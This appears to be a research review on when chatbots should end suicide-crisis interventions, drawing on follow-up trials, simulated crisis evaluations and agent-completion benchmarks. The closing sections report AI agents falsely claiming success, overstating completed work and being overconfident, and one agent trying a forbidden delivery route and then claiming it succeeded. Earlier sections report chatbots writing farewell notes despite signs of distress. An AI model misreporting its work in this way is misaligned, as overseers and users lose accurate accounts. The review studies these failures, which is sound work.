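Gould, Munfakh and colleagues (2012), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, interviewed 376 suicidal callers to 16 centres, on average two weeks after the call, to see whether they had followed up on referrals. Of those referred to a new mental health service, 14.3% had done so, compared with 68.1% of those referred back to a current or former provider. Including callers who ignored the referral but found help elsewhere, about half of those with a mental health referral saw someone. Among those who weren't already in treatment when they called, only 24.1% did.

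A chatbot that gives the name of a clinic to a user without a therapist should therefore assume that the user probably won't see anyone in the next two weeks. It would do better to ask whether the user already knows a professional, and to help them get in touch. Even then, the chatbot remains responsible until that professional confirms the handover.

More than half of the callers who used no service gave reasons such as expecting the problem to get better by itself or thinking they could handle it alone. Among suicidal callers, 41.2% mentioned money or insurance. A follow-up message can be used to ask about these obstacles, whereas a referral at the end of a conversation comes before the person has run into them.

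Follow-up seems to get more people into care. In a randomised trial of 181 young people in emergency departments, 92% of those who received family support and follow-up calls went on to outpatient treatment, compared with 76% of the others. But follow-up may not prevent attempts mainly through treatment. In the jail trial, differences in how much treatment people received explained none of the benefit. An agent should still check whether an appointment took place, but it should not assume that its own contact no longer matters after the appointment.

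### Follow-up calls from the Lifeline

Crisis lines also make follow-up calls. Gould, Lake and colleagues studied 550 suicidal callers who had received follow-up from 41 counsellors at six centres (*Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline*). Of the callers interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said it had kept them safe.

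This is weaker evidence than a trial because there was no similar group of callers who received no follow-up. The answers also come only from people who could be reached and agreed to talk. And 79.6% can't be an estimate of lives saved, because far fewer than 80% of such callers would have died without the calls. In Miller and colleagues' study, two of the 497 emergency patients who received usual care died by suicide within a year.

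The interviews are more useful as a guide to what to talk about. Callers were more likely to say the follow-up had reduced their risk if the counsellor had talked with them about ways to distract themselves, people to call for help, and their reasons for dying. A chatbot that asks only "Are you feeling better today?" covers none of these topics.

### Automated messages

Cost is the obvious reason to automate follow-up, since an AI agent could send thousands of check-ins for almost nothing. *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes the ED-SAFE calls as resource-intensive and hard to sustain without research support.

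The 2026 review by Spahn and colleagues includes only one randomised test of an automated message. Van der Burgt and colleagues studied 772 people who had taken a self-test on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention service, and who had severe suicidal thoughts and little motivation to contact the helpline. Some saw a short message that addressed their own reasons for not getting in touch, and the rest saw standard advice. Of the people who saw the personal message, 33.1% used the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the others. The personal message did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later, so an agent that judged its messages by such statements would have counted this one as a success.

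That message appeared straight after a self-test, so it is weak evidence about a check-in the next day. Two larger American trials of text messages are closer to that situation. In SPRING, everyone gets usual care, and two of the three groups also get caring texts. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's *Effectiveness of two way caring texts vs one way caring texts* describes a schedule of 25 texts over 12 months. People in one group can't reply, while follow-up specialists answer anyone in the other group who writes back. BiotechHunter's *Comparing Suicide Prevention Interventions to Guide Follow-up Care* lists 854 participants and a completion date of March 2026. The other trial, SPARC, gives everyone a safety plan or a similar plan for support, then compares phone calls with caring texts or emails. Veeva's *Suicide Prevention Among Recipients of Care* lists 1,520 participants.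 Neither trial appears to have published results yet.

SPRING should help show whether a message has to allow a reply. An AI agent could use that finding to decide whether a plain scheduled text is enough or somebody has to be ready to respond. But people answer the replies in SPRING, so even a good result wouldn't show that an AI could take their place.

Whether caring contacts from an AI agent would help depends on why such contacts work, which researchers don't know. If a text mainly reminds people that help exists, it may not matter who or what wrote it. The more common theory is that the messages make people feel connected to others. In *Patient perspectives on an intervention after suicide attempt*, a French-speaking patient said of a nurse's calls, "I felt like I had a friend calling back to check in on me". People may not feel this about a message they know is automatic, and an agent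 shouldn't create the feeling by hiding that it is an AI.

### Consent and privacy

An agent should ask for permission to follow up before the conversation ends, because it may not get another chance. In the 2012 study, Lifeline counsellors waited until the very end of the call to ask 996 callers whether researchers could contact them, and 20.4% said no. People might refuse a check-in from the service itself less often. If someone does refuse, a helper who planned to settle the remaining doubts the next day has to settle more of them before the conversation ends.

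The person can also name somebody else to contact. Participants in ED-SAFE could choose a partner, relative or friend to receive up to four calls. One in five had someone who took part. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature also relies on someone the user chose in advance.

A follow-up message can do harm if the wrong person reads it. For example, a relative might see "Are you still having thoughts of suicide?" on the user's phone. The agent should agree with the user on where to send the message and what it will say. Motto and Bostrom's letters would have revealed little to anyone else who read them, and "Hi, just checking in as we agreed" reveals even less.

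Some projects contact people who never asked for it. Spahn and colleagues describe a Chinese project that used machine learning to find suicidal comments on the social network Weibo and then sent private messages to the people who had posted them. About 69% of respondents found this acceptable. In an Israeli project in which volunteers replied to suicidal posts, 70% of 116 responses were positive and 10% negative. People who felt watched may not have answered, and the review notes unresolved concerns about privacy. An agent already in conversation with someone can avoid uninvited contact by asking whether they want to hear from it again.

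### When to check again

The first contact should come early. Ghanbari and colleagues cite research showing that the risk of another attempt is highest in the month after discharge, especially in the first week. The French callers rang at one month, when much of this period had passed. Stanley and colleagues' calls were meant to start within 72 hours, the same limit the 988 Lifeline sets. None of these trials compared starting days, so they don't show whether calling within 24 hours is better than calling within 72.

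There is no agreed number of contacts either. *A systematic review of existing brief interventions for youth following suicide attempt* (2026) found that the number ranged from one to eleven. The French-speaking patients valued their calls but found them intrusive when they came too often or without an agreed time, and some were sorry that the calls stopped after three months. A chatbot could reasonably check in the next day, within the week and after a month, at times the user has chosen, and say in advance which message will be the last.

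Stanley and colleagues had a better stopping rule. Their calls were meant to continue until the patient had started outpatient care or no longer wanted them, which ties the end of follow-up to an event and not just to a date. A patient has the right to decline further calls, but the helper should record that as a refusal and not as a sign of safety.

### When nobody answers

Any follow-up service will often get no response. In the jail trial, 98% of participants attended the first session, but only 27% completed the four calls clinicians aimed for. These participants had agreed to take part, and both the jail trial and ED-SAFE excluded people without a phone, so non-response may be even more common elsewhere.

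The young callers whom the Beijing hotline couldn't reach had more often reported high suicidal intent than those it reached, so silence is no reason for an agent to be less concerned. But silence usually isn't an emergency. If ED-SAFE's advisers had sent the police to everyone who never completed a call, they would have sent them to 197 of 502 patients, most of whom were probably in no immediate danger.

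An agent can instead follow the advisers' example by trying several times, at different hours, and then sending a message that expresses concern, repeats how to get help and doesn't require an answer. If the user named a contact and agreed that the agent could reach out to them, it can try that person too. To go further, the agent needs a stronger reason than silence, such as the user saying in the last conversation that they intended to act that night. After the last planned attempt, the agent may stop sending messages, but the danger stays on record as unresolved.

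## Tests of AI models in simulated crises

Most of the evidence so far is about people helping other people. Researchers study AI models in simulated crises because it would be unethical to expose suicidal people to a chatbot to test whether it responds badly. A clinician or a second AI model plays the person at risk, and clinicians or another model rate the chatbot's replies. In some tests they rate the reply to a single message, while in a *multi-turn test* they rate a whole conversation, so they can see if the chatbot drops the subject too early.

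### Fewer invitations to keep talking

The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 43 American mental health professionals, three of them trainees, played people at risk in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a fully open-source language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

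The participants played up to five fictional clients. Each client had seven statements to make, one per turn, and each statement introduced a new risk factor: a stressful event, hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression, a past stay in a psychiatric hospital, past suicidal thoughts, past self-harm without suicidal intent, or a past suicide attempt. The order differed between clients. Participants put each statement into their own words, sent it, and marked which of five things the reply did: name the risk, show empathy, encourage the client to seek support, give a specific resource such as a hotline, and invite the client to keep talking. This produced 829 annotated replies.

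Only 14% of the replies invited the client to continue, and the odds of an invitation fell by nearly half every two turns. When the latest message was about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh.

The model became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on, so it wasn't overlooking it. It also expressed empathy and encouraged people to seek support in nearly every reply. A person could therefore receive a kind message that recognised the danger and recommended talking to someone, but left no obvious opening to say more. When one participant wrote that they had just been fired, the model gave eight numbered suggestions, offered to answer further questions and wished them good luck with the job search. As in the telephone calls that Schegloff and Sacks studied, advice followed by good wishes can easily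 sound like the end of a conversation.

Judd and colleagues interpret the decline as withdrawal in response to signs of suicide risk, but their design can't separate the effect of risk from that of conversation length. Each turn added exactly one risk factor, so the seventh turn always carried the most risk. The model might issue fewer invitations late in any conversation, even one with no signs of suicide risk. Participants were also told not to adapt their messages to the replies, so any invitation went unanswered, which may have made the model less likely to repeat it.

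The clients' situations were also less urgent than the word "crisis" suggests, since none of the seven risk factors was a present wish to die. Only one participant judged each reply, and some participants marked invitations much more often than others. The results cover one model and five of the 5,040 possible orders of the statements. In the version published in 2026, Judd and colleagues say only that the finding "possibly" extends to other language models.

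An earlier study by Santos and colleagues, in which three clinicians applied the same five criteria to several commercial models, gives some support for that extension. Judd and colleagues describe those models' behaviour as similarly inconsistent, so OLMo is probably not a complete exception. But the models each answered single messages, so the study can't show whether invitations become rarer over a conversation.

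A developer could easily track how often a model's replies invite the user to say more. But a model that added "Would you like to talk more about this?" to every message would get a perfect score and soon become tiresome. The invitation matters most when the model is about to leave the subject.

### Helping with the task anyway

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a much larger test. In August 2026 it reported on more than 50,000 simulated multi-turn conversations between dozens of AI models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The test measured 14 behaviours. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats, but not the chats themselves, to make the simulated users more lifelike.

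According to Axios' *Study*, leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were too willing to help with farewell notes, creative writing about suicide and similar tasks, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. In some replies, they told the user to seek support but still supplied the requested material. This is a limited improvement on older models, which more often supplied it without expressing concern.

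Continuing with a task can be appropriate, as when helping the algebra student with question 6 does her no harm and gives her a reason to keep writing. But a request for a farewell note is itself evidence of danger, and writing the note may help the person prepare. If the chatbot gives a hotline number and then writes the note, it has in effect ended the intervention within a single message.

The company mpathic found a similar weakness with subtle signs of danger. It tested six major models using 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, that 50 licensed clinicians had designed. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous cases. Danielle Schlosser, one of mpathic's founders, adds that advice tends to get worse in long conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards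 can weaken in them.

The decision to end an intervention often involves both difficulties, because it comes late in the conversation and may depend on an ambiguous remark like "I'm fine now". A model that responds well to a first, explicit disclosure may therefore do much worse at judging whether the danger has passed.

Leading AI companies pay mpathic to help improve their models in high-risk conversations, so it has a commercial interest in tests that reveal problems it can help fix. Some of the companies it tests are also its customers.

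### Scripts that only get worse

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) rated AI models' replies at successive stages of a crisis. They started from 18 reported cases of serious harm linked to chatbots, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They used GPT-5 to write 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. In each scenario, the user's messages moved through three to five clinical stages. In the suicide scenarios, the user went from pain and hopelessness to a growing desire to die, and then to being capable of an attempt.

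The researchers gave these messages to four models and had a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, classify each reply after the opening messages. It classified 53% of these replies as improving the situation, 10% as neutral and 37% as worsening it.

The 37% is an average over all six conditions and four very different models, so it is a poor guide to any particular chatbot. In the suicide scripts, GPT-5 improved the situation with 92% of its replies, while Sao10K Euryale, a hobbyist-adapted model often used for role play and companionship, worsened it with 59% of its replies.

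The models did worst at the first stage, when the signs of distress were faint. The only exception was a fifth stage, which only the homicide scripts had. Of the replies that weren't neutral, 52% improved the situation at stage one and 62% did at stage three. This matters when deciding whether an intervention is complete, because a crisis that returns after a calm spell may also begin with faint signs. If models notice danger mainly when users state it plainly, they may miss the early signs that a crisis is returning.

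The scripts have a serious drawback for studying when an intervention should end, because GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in advance. The next message was the same whether the model had just been helpful or cruel, and the suicide scripts moved towards an attempt whatever the model did. Since the danger never passes in such a test, the test can't detect a model that would keep intervening after the danger had passed.

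GPT-5-mini also rated each reply without the earlier conversation, because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues didn't want earlier replies to influence the rating. But this meant the ratings couldn't reflect whether a hotline number was appearing for the first time or the fifth, or whether a reply failed to account for a disclosure from ten messages before.

### What VERA-MH scores

VERA-MH is an open-source test from the US mental health company Spring Health. It rates whole conversations in which a simulated user responds to what the chatbot writes. In the current version, one AI model plays 100 different people and another judges the conversations by answering up to 35 multiple-choice questions, most of them yes or no (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*).

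The questions cover five areas: whether the chatbot detects possible risk, confirms it with clear questions, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and respects the limits of AI. None of these areas is about how the conversation ends, but several scoring rules affect endings.

The first concerns repeated questions. To get the top rating for confirming risk, a chatbot must ask at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. If it repeats safety questions without any sign of increased risk, its rating drops to "suboptimal". This discourages pestering, but it could also discourage the second check that crisis counsellors make before closing. A better rule would allow one further question when the conversation is about to leave the subject.

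When scoring the chatbot, the judge can mark guidance to human care as "not relevant" if the user denies having suicidal thoughts after the chatbot detects possible risk. This is reasonable if the user was quoting a song. But a denial is weak evidence of safety, so it shouldn't always excuse the chatbot from offering further help.

VERA-MH covers only the text of a conversation. It doesn't cover pop-ups or transfers to a human that happen elsewhere, so it can't show whether a transfer took place. Because it scores each conversation separately, it also can't show whether the chatbot took the danger into account in a later conversation.

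The most worrying result concerns an earlier stage of the conversation and comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. In half of them, the AI judge found a high potential for harm because the chatbot had failed to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A chatbot that hasn't found out how much danger someone is in can't tell whether the danger has fallen.

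### Closure as a score out of five

Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) score closure directly in *PanicToCalm*. They trained a model, PACER, to help people through panic attacks. PACER follows the stages of *psychological first aid*, a method for supporting people in acute distress. It first finds out what is happening and guides the person somewhere safe, then calms them, and finally encourages them to see a human counsellor and ends on a positive note.

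GPT-4o played 200 people having panic attacks and then rated the helpers from 1 to 5 on six skills. The table shows the ratings for two of those skills.

| Model | Stabilisation | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| PACER, fully trained | 3.99 | 4.23 |
| PACER, after the first round of training | 3.72 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.78 |
| CAMEL, trained for cognitive behavioural therapy | 2.70 | 2.65 |

After its first round of training, PACER scored higher than GPT-4o for closure but lower for stabilisation. The difference is small, and GPT-4o also played the patients and gave the scores. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to end a conversation well without being better at calming the person. PACER's training dialogues all had a proper final stage, so it may have learnt what a good ending usually looks like.

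PACER also had to decide when each stage was finished. In its second round of training, Lee and colleagues asked the simulated patient after each turn whether the goal of the current stage had been met, for example whether they were now calm. They then trained PACER to prefer the decision that matched the patient's answer.

This is sensible for panic, where the helper is mainly trying to help the person feel calm. It would be dangerous to use the same approach for suicide risk, because someone can feel calm and still intend to die. A model trained this way would learn to accept "I'm fine now" as enough evidence that the person is safe.

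Human evaluators disagreed more than the scores suggest. Three experts with clinical backgrounds preferred PACER in 66% of comparisons and GPT-4o in 30%. Three people who had experienced panic or anxiety disorders split almost evenly between the two. This second group gave more weight to empathy and understanding, so a brisk, well-structured ending may appeal more to professionals than to the people who receive it.

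### How the test conversations end

Every simulated conversation has to stop somewhere, and the rule for stopping it determines what the test can reveal.

| Test | What stops the conversation | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Judd and colleagues | The client's seven statements run out | How someone would have answered an invitation to go on |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | The script reaches its last stage | Whether a better reply would have changed what the user did |
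| Bentley and colleagues | 20 turns or 4,000 words, always after a chatbot reply | What the user made of the last reply |
| Belli and colleagues | The user gives up, or the conversation reaches 30 turns | Whether a user who left was safe |

None of these tests let the chatbot decide when the conversation ends. It can drop the subject or write what sounds like a goodbye, but either the next message still arrives or the conversation reaches its turn limit. If a conversation stops at turn 20, the test can't show whether the chatbot would have closed too early at turn 21 or kept repeating itself until turn 60.

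Bentley and colleagues let the chatbot send the last message so that it could respond to a late disclosure. This makes the test fairer to the chatbot, but it leaves out the user's reply, which is the most useful evidence about a closing message. If the chatbot ends with "Is there anything else you want to talk about tonight?", the user never gets to answer.

Belli and colleagues added the rule that lets users give up because the simulated users in early versions of VERA-MH thanked the chatbot profusely and spent a long time on pleasantries. The rule told them to leave if they felt they wouldn't get any more good information, and many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Real users of text services often leave abruptly too, but the simulated users leave because the chatbot isn't useful, while a real person might have other reasons. A chatbot that annoys people may also have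 shorter conversations, which give it fewer chances to make other mistakes.

*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also reports that in simulations of ordinary counselling, clients often switch from resisting the counsellor to complying after only a few turns. The client then appears to make progress that the counsellor may have done nothing to bring about.

If a simulated session ends when the client agrees with the counsellor, the test will record many artificial changes of heart as successes. If it ends at a stalemate, the counsellor never has to find another approach. Stopping when the client's mood falls very low is worse, because that is when a real person would most need the counsellor to continue. A test can use these rules to save time, but it should report separately the sessions that each rule stopped and count none of them as resolved.

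Trimming a conversation afterwards can also hide mistakes. Qin and colleagues trimmed their dialogues to avoid unnatural extensions, which makes sense when two AI models exchange farewells for ten turns. But if the counsellor is prolonging the conversation, trimming may remove the evidence that the intervention went on too long.

### When the danger comes back

A test of the algebra student's case would have someone disclose suicidal thoughts, seem to recover, change the subject and later give a sign that the danger has returned. None of the results described here are specific to such conversations. The closest are from the depression scripts of Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, in which a major episode is followed by milder symptoms and then by recurrent or chronic depression. Their anorexia scripts also include a partial remission. But the main results by stage combine all the conditions,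 so they don't show whether the models noticed a relapse.

A designer could build such a test from pairs of simulated users. In each pair, both users disclose suicidal thoughts, talk for ten minutes and then write, "I'm fine now, thanks. Can we do question 6?" Only one of them is safe. Three questions later, that user writes that algebra is boring, while the other, who is still in danger, writes that there is no point in learning this any more.

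The chatbot can't distinguish the two users when they send the same message, so it shouldn't be penalised for that. The test should measure how often the chatbot asks about safety again after the second user's remark, and how often it interrupts the first user for no good reason. These measurements give the rates of both kinds of error, which Wald's method requires and a single safety score doesn't provide. A longer version could bring both users back the next day to see whether the chatbot remembers.

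VERA-MH already has some of the necessary parts. Of its 100 personas, 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk and 30 at low risk. The other ten are at no risk and serve as a control group, which can show whether a chatbot raises false alarms. The test would also need personas who had been in danger and no longer were, to show whether a chatbot keeps intervening after the danger has passed.

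### What simulated users and AI judges can show

Simulations have a major advantage over real transcripts because the designer decides how much danger the user is in. A service may never learn whether a real texter who wrote "I'm fine now" was telling the truth, but a designer can make the statement false and count how many chatbots accept it.

This works only if the simulated user behaves as specified, which often doesn't happen. Clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues perceived the intended level of suicide risk in 72% of ratings, and their other ratings were usually too low. They perceived the intended level of openness in only 37%. A user who is supposed to hide the danger may therefore reveal it, which makes the test too easy. The clinicians rated the realism of the users' communication 2.9 out of 5 on average and remarked that the users tended to repeat themselves. Bentley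 and colleagues have since given the simulated users a memory of their earlier statements, which seems to help.

A simulated recovery is even harder to interpret. If a simulated user reports feeling better after a conversation, the chatbot may have helped, or the model playing the user may just have become agreeable, as Qin and colleagues observed. Such a test can show that a chatbot asked the right questions, but not that asking them makes a real person safer.

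AI judges have improved. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which the judge was more lenient than clinicians and agreed with them on only 41% of ratings of how well the chatbot probed for risk. After changes to the scoring guide, Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' majority view, and 0.77 among the clinicians themselves.

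That is good enough to compare versions of a chatbot, but not to certify one as safe. The AI judge missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings in which most clinicians saw a high potential for harm, depending on which model was used. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so the clinical standard used to test the judge is partly unsettled. All six clinicians and all the researchers worked for Spring Health, and the researchers also hold shares in the company.

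AI judges can also reward the wrong skill. Qin and colleagues tested 19 counsellor models and found that an AI judge gave general-purpose models the highest marks on most measures. With resistant clients, these models mostly gave information and asked safe questions instead of addressing the resistance. The clients stayed cooperative and the transcripts read well. An AI judge might also give high marks to a chatbot that ends a crisis conversation smoothly because it never asks the question that could reopen it.

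## Tests of whether AI agents know a task is finished

Unlike a crisis conversation, a software or office task usually has a result that researchers can check, such as whether a file has reached another server or a refund is in the database. They can therefore compare an AI agent's statement that it has finished with what it did.

### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

*Premature termination* means stopping before a task has reached its required end state. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists it next to its opposite, *termination miss*, in which an agent keeps taking steps after the task is complete. The two correspond roughly to premature closure and over-extended intervention.

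*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives an example of the first. Qwen3.7-max was given a whole research project to carry out. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it announced that it was stopping and ended the run with a hypothesis but no experiments.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known count of the ways AI agents working in teams fail. Premature termination made up 6.2% of the failures, missing or incomplete checks 8.2%, checks that wrongly approved bad work 9.1%, and not recognising when the task was complete 12.4%. These agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Newer taxonomies don't replace these figures, because they mostly don't measure how common each failure is. Bi and colleagues, for example, planted each type of failure in their data in roughly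 equal numbers.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the failure closest to premature termination is an agent filing a result while a request to another agent is still outstanding. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes agents that transfer a conversation to a human, treat the transfer as the end of the job, and skip the closing steps the task required. A chatbot that closes a case after giving out a hotline number makes a similar mistake.

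How often an agent carries on after finishing a task depends heavily on the model. In the simulated physical tasks of *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes. In 201 of them it never reported that it had finished, and mostly kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake four times. Completing a task and recognizing that it is complete seem to be partly separate abilities.

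### False claims of success

Current models still often report success when they have failed. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents controlling robots in 30 tasks, such as building a house of blocks from a picture. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9%.

These figures show that "done" is very weak evidence of success. Claude Code failed about 30% of its episodes overall, and 26% of those it declared complete. A declaration of completion therefore lowered the probability of failure by only about four percentage points, less than "I'm OK now" lowered the probability of danger in the invented example.

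The problem also occurs in customer service, where an agent could look up the record instead of having to judge a physical scene from camera images, which makes robot control hard. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 1,730 failed conversations from a test with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. The share that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to use that reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

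False claims made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check whether the problem was fixed. Advani suggests that this independent check discouraged false claims, but telecom was the only domain that had one, so something else about its tasks could explain the difference.

Studies of real programming work find the same kind of error. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of these objections, 22.58% involved inaccurate reports of the agent's own work. Objections became less common over time, but the share that involved inaccurate reports grew. Developers can object only to errors they notice, so *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*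 (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked a random sample of 435 reports against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

Some of those claims were minor, such as a wrong count of files. But Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn, and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. Often the agent had done real work and run real checks. One agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another relied on a health check of the previous version to report that a new fix was "deployed and healthy".

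### Stated confidence and actual success

An agent's confidence could still be useful if it were lower when the work was wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent finished a task, a second agent running the same model read the solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

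| Model | Average stated probability of success | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates were too high, and the models gave similar estimates to correct and incorrect solutions, so a developer could not fix the problem by subtracting a constant amount. The models did slightly better when they judged the task before anyone had attempted it, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution raised their estimates, though the difference may be due to chance.

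Claude's doubts partway through a task were no more informative. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. The drop was slightly larger on tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed, so an agent that expresses doubt late in a task isn't necessarily failing.

These models are several versions old, and overconfidence may be declining in some model families. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its chances of success on short coding tasks, but newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones. GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

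### Giving the agent an explicit end condition

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent exactly what counts as finished. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tried this with agents based on seven models. Each agent had to copy a file to another site in a live data service, where changes take time to spread, and confirm that it had arrived within 30 seconds.

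With the ordinary request, the agents missed this goal in 23 of 56 runs. When they also received the exact target, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until they reached either one, they missed it in 8 of 56. Under both conditions, agents that missed the goal usually reported success anyway. They did so in all 23 failures with the ordinary request and in 6 of the 8 with the added instructions.

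An agent without a clear condition for finishing has to invent one, and may then conclude too easily that it has met it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines 45 tasks that an agent running the model Kimi K3 failed. In 35 of them, the agent wrote a final report, and each time it stated that it had verified every requirement.

### Using a separate checker

A second model can check the first one's work, but its accuracy depends greatly on what it looks at. Advani asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to tell false successes from real ones by reading the conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task requirements. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

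A much simpler program, trained on word patterns in earlier conversations, did better. If staff could review 10% of conversations, the program's choices would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best of the five models. But half of its alarms were false, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

Newer models are better at checking agents' reports, especially when given specific instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agents' reports and the records of their work. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when asked only whether it could find any. It caught 87%, with fewer false alarms, when told to compare each claim in turn with the record and look for known types of error.

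Judging the evidence afresh also seems to help. Bai and colleagues showed a new judge the last camera images that the robot agents had already received. It recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims of completion and 80.9% of Codex's, even though the judge for Codex was the same model as the agent. The agents had made most of these claims without looking at the scene again.

Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a probability. The share of failed solutions that received a probability of at least 70% dropped from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad solutions about equally, so the model got no better at telling them apart.

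When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal to one team of agents, the team's task success improved by 15.6%.

### Checking the state of the world

The most reliable remedy is to disregard the agent's account and check the result. Orzechowski and colleagues had an independent program check the data service every three seconds until the deadline, then used its findings to evaluate easier ways of judging completion. The table covers the tasks of copying a file and deleting a file from every site.

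| How completion was judged | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No error messages or service alarms | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model reading the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the files when the agent reported | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The model that read the transcript avoided false approvals by approving very little, and it accepted none of the 40 successful deletions. Checking the files once worked well for copying but badly for deletion.

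In 20 of the 21 cases where an agent falsely reported a successful copy, it had checked something first. In six cases, it saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway. In five, it took the service's acceptance of the transfer request as proof of arrival. An agent that treats a referral as a completed handover makes a similar mistake.

Orzechowski and colleagues then prevented agents from reporting completion until the independent checking program had confirmed it. If the check failed, the system sent the agent back to the task or waited and checked again. Of 112 copying runs, 109 ended in a confirmed completion, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three ended with the status "unverified". For the two models with itemised bills, the extra attempts added 5–17% to the cost.

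Training agents with a check that looks only at the final result can fail to discourage false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips by a route it had no permission to use, and the system blocked the attempt. One agent admitted that it had been blocked, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. An automatic checker that looked only at the final state gave both the full reward.

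### How far this carries over to a crisis

None of these studies involved a person at risk, so their error rates can't be applied to chatbots talking with someone in crisis. But the agents overstated their success even when contrary evidence was available to them, and there is little reason to expect better judgement when the only evidence is a few typed sentences.

A crisis also has no test suite, though a designer can write some conditions that software could check, such as whether the student's sister has replied that she is with the student, or whether a crisis team has confirmed contact. Other conditions are easy to check but prove less. Orzechowski and colleagues' program compared only the size of the copied file, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed. Similarly, a check that a safety plan has been completed could pass while the person still intends to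 die.

The person's state can also change after the check. *Incident-Arena* (2026) reports a similar problem in 17 runs where an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, whatever the agent did. In 11 of them, the agent reported the fault as resolved after a test happened to succeed before the fault returned. An agent repairing a database could avoid this error by monitoring it for a few minutes. Suicidal thoughts may return hours or days later, so the equivalent for a chatbot is to follow up later rather than prolong the conversation.

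The hardest difference between a crisis and a data service is that in a crisis the user, who is the main source of information, may hide their state. A second model that reads the transcript has only the same statements to go on. It could catch a chatbot that recorded "safe" when the user had only said "thanks", but not a user's false "I'm fine now".

Even an honest answer may cover less than the agent assumes. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists a failure in which a user with several problems confirms something about only one, and the agent goes ahead without asking about the rest. For example, the student might mean only that she feels better about the break-up.

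The "unverified" status transfers best to crisis conversations with a chatbot, most of which would have to end with that status without outside confirmation. A system that kept sending the chatbot back until somebody confirmed that the user was safe would pester people, so the check should control only what the chatbot records and leave it free to change the subject.

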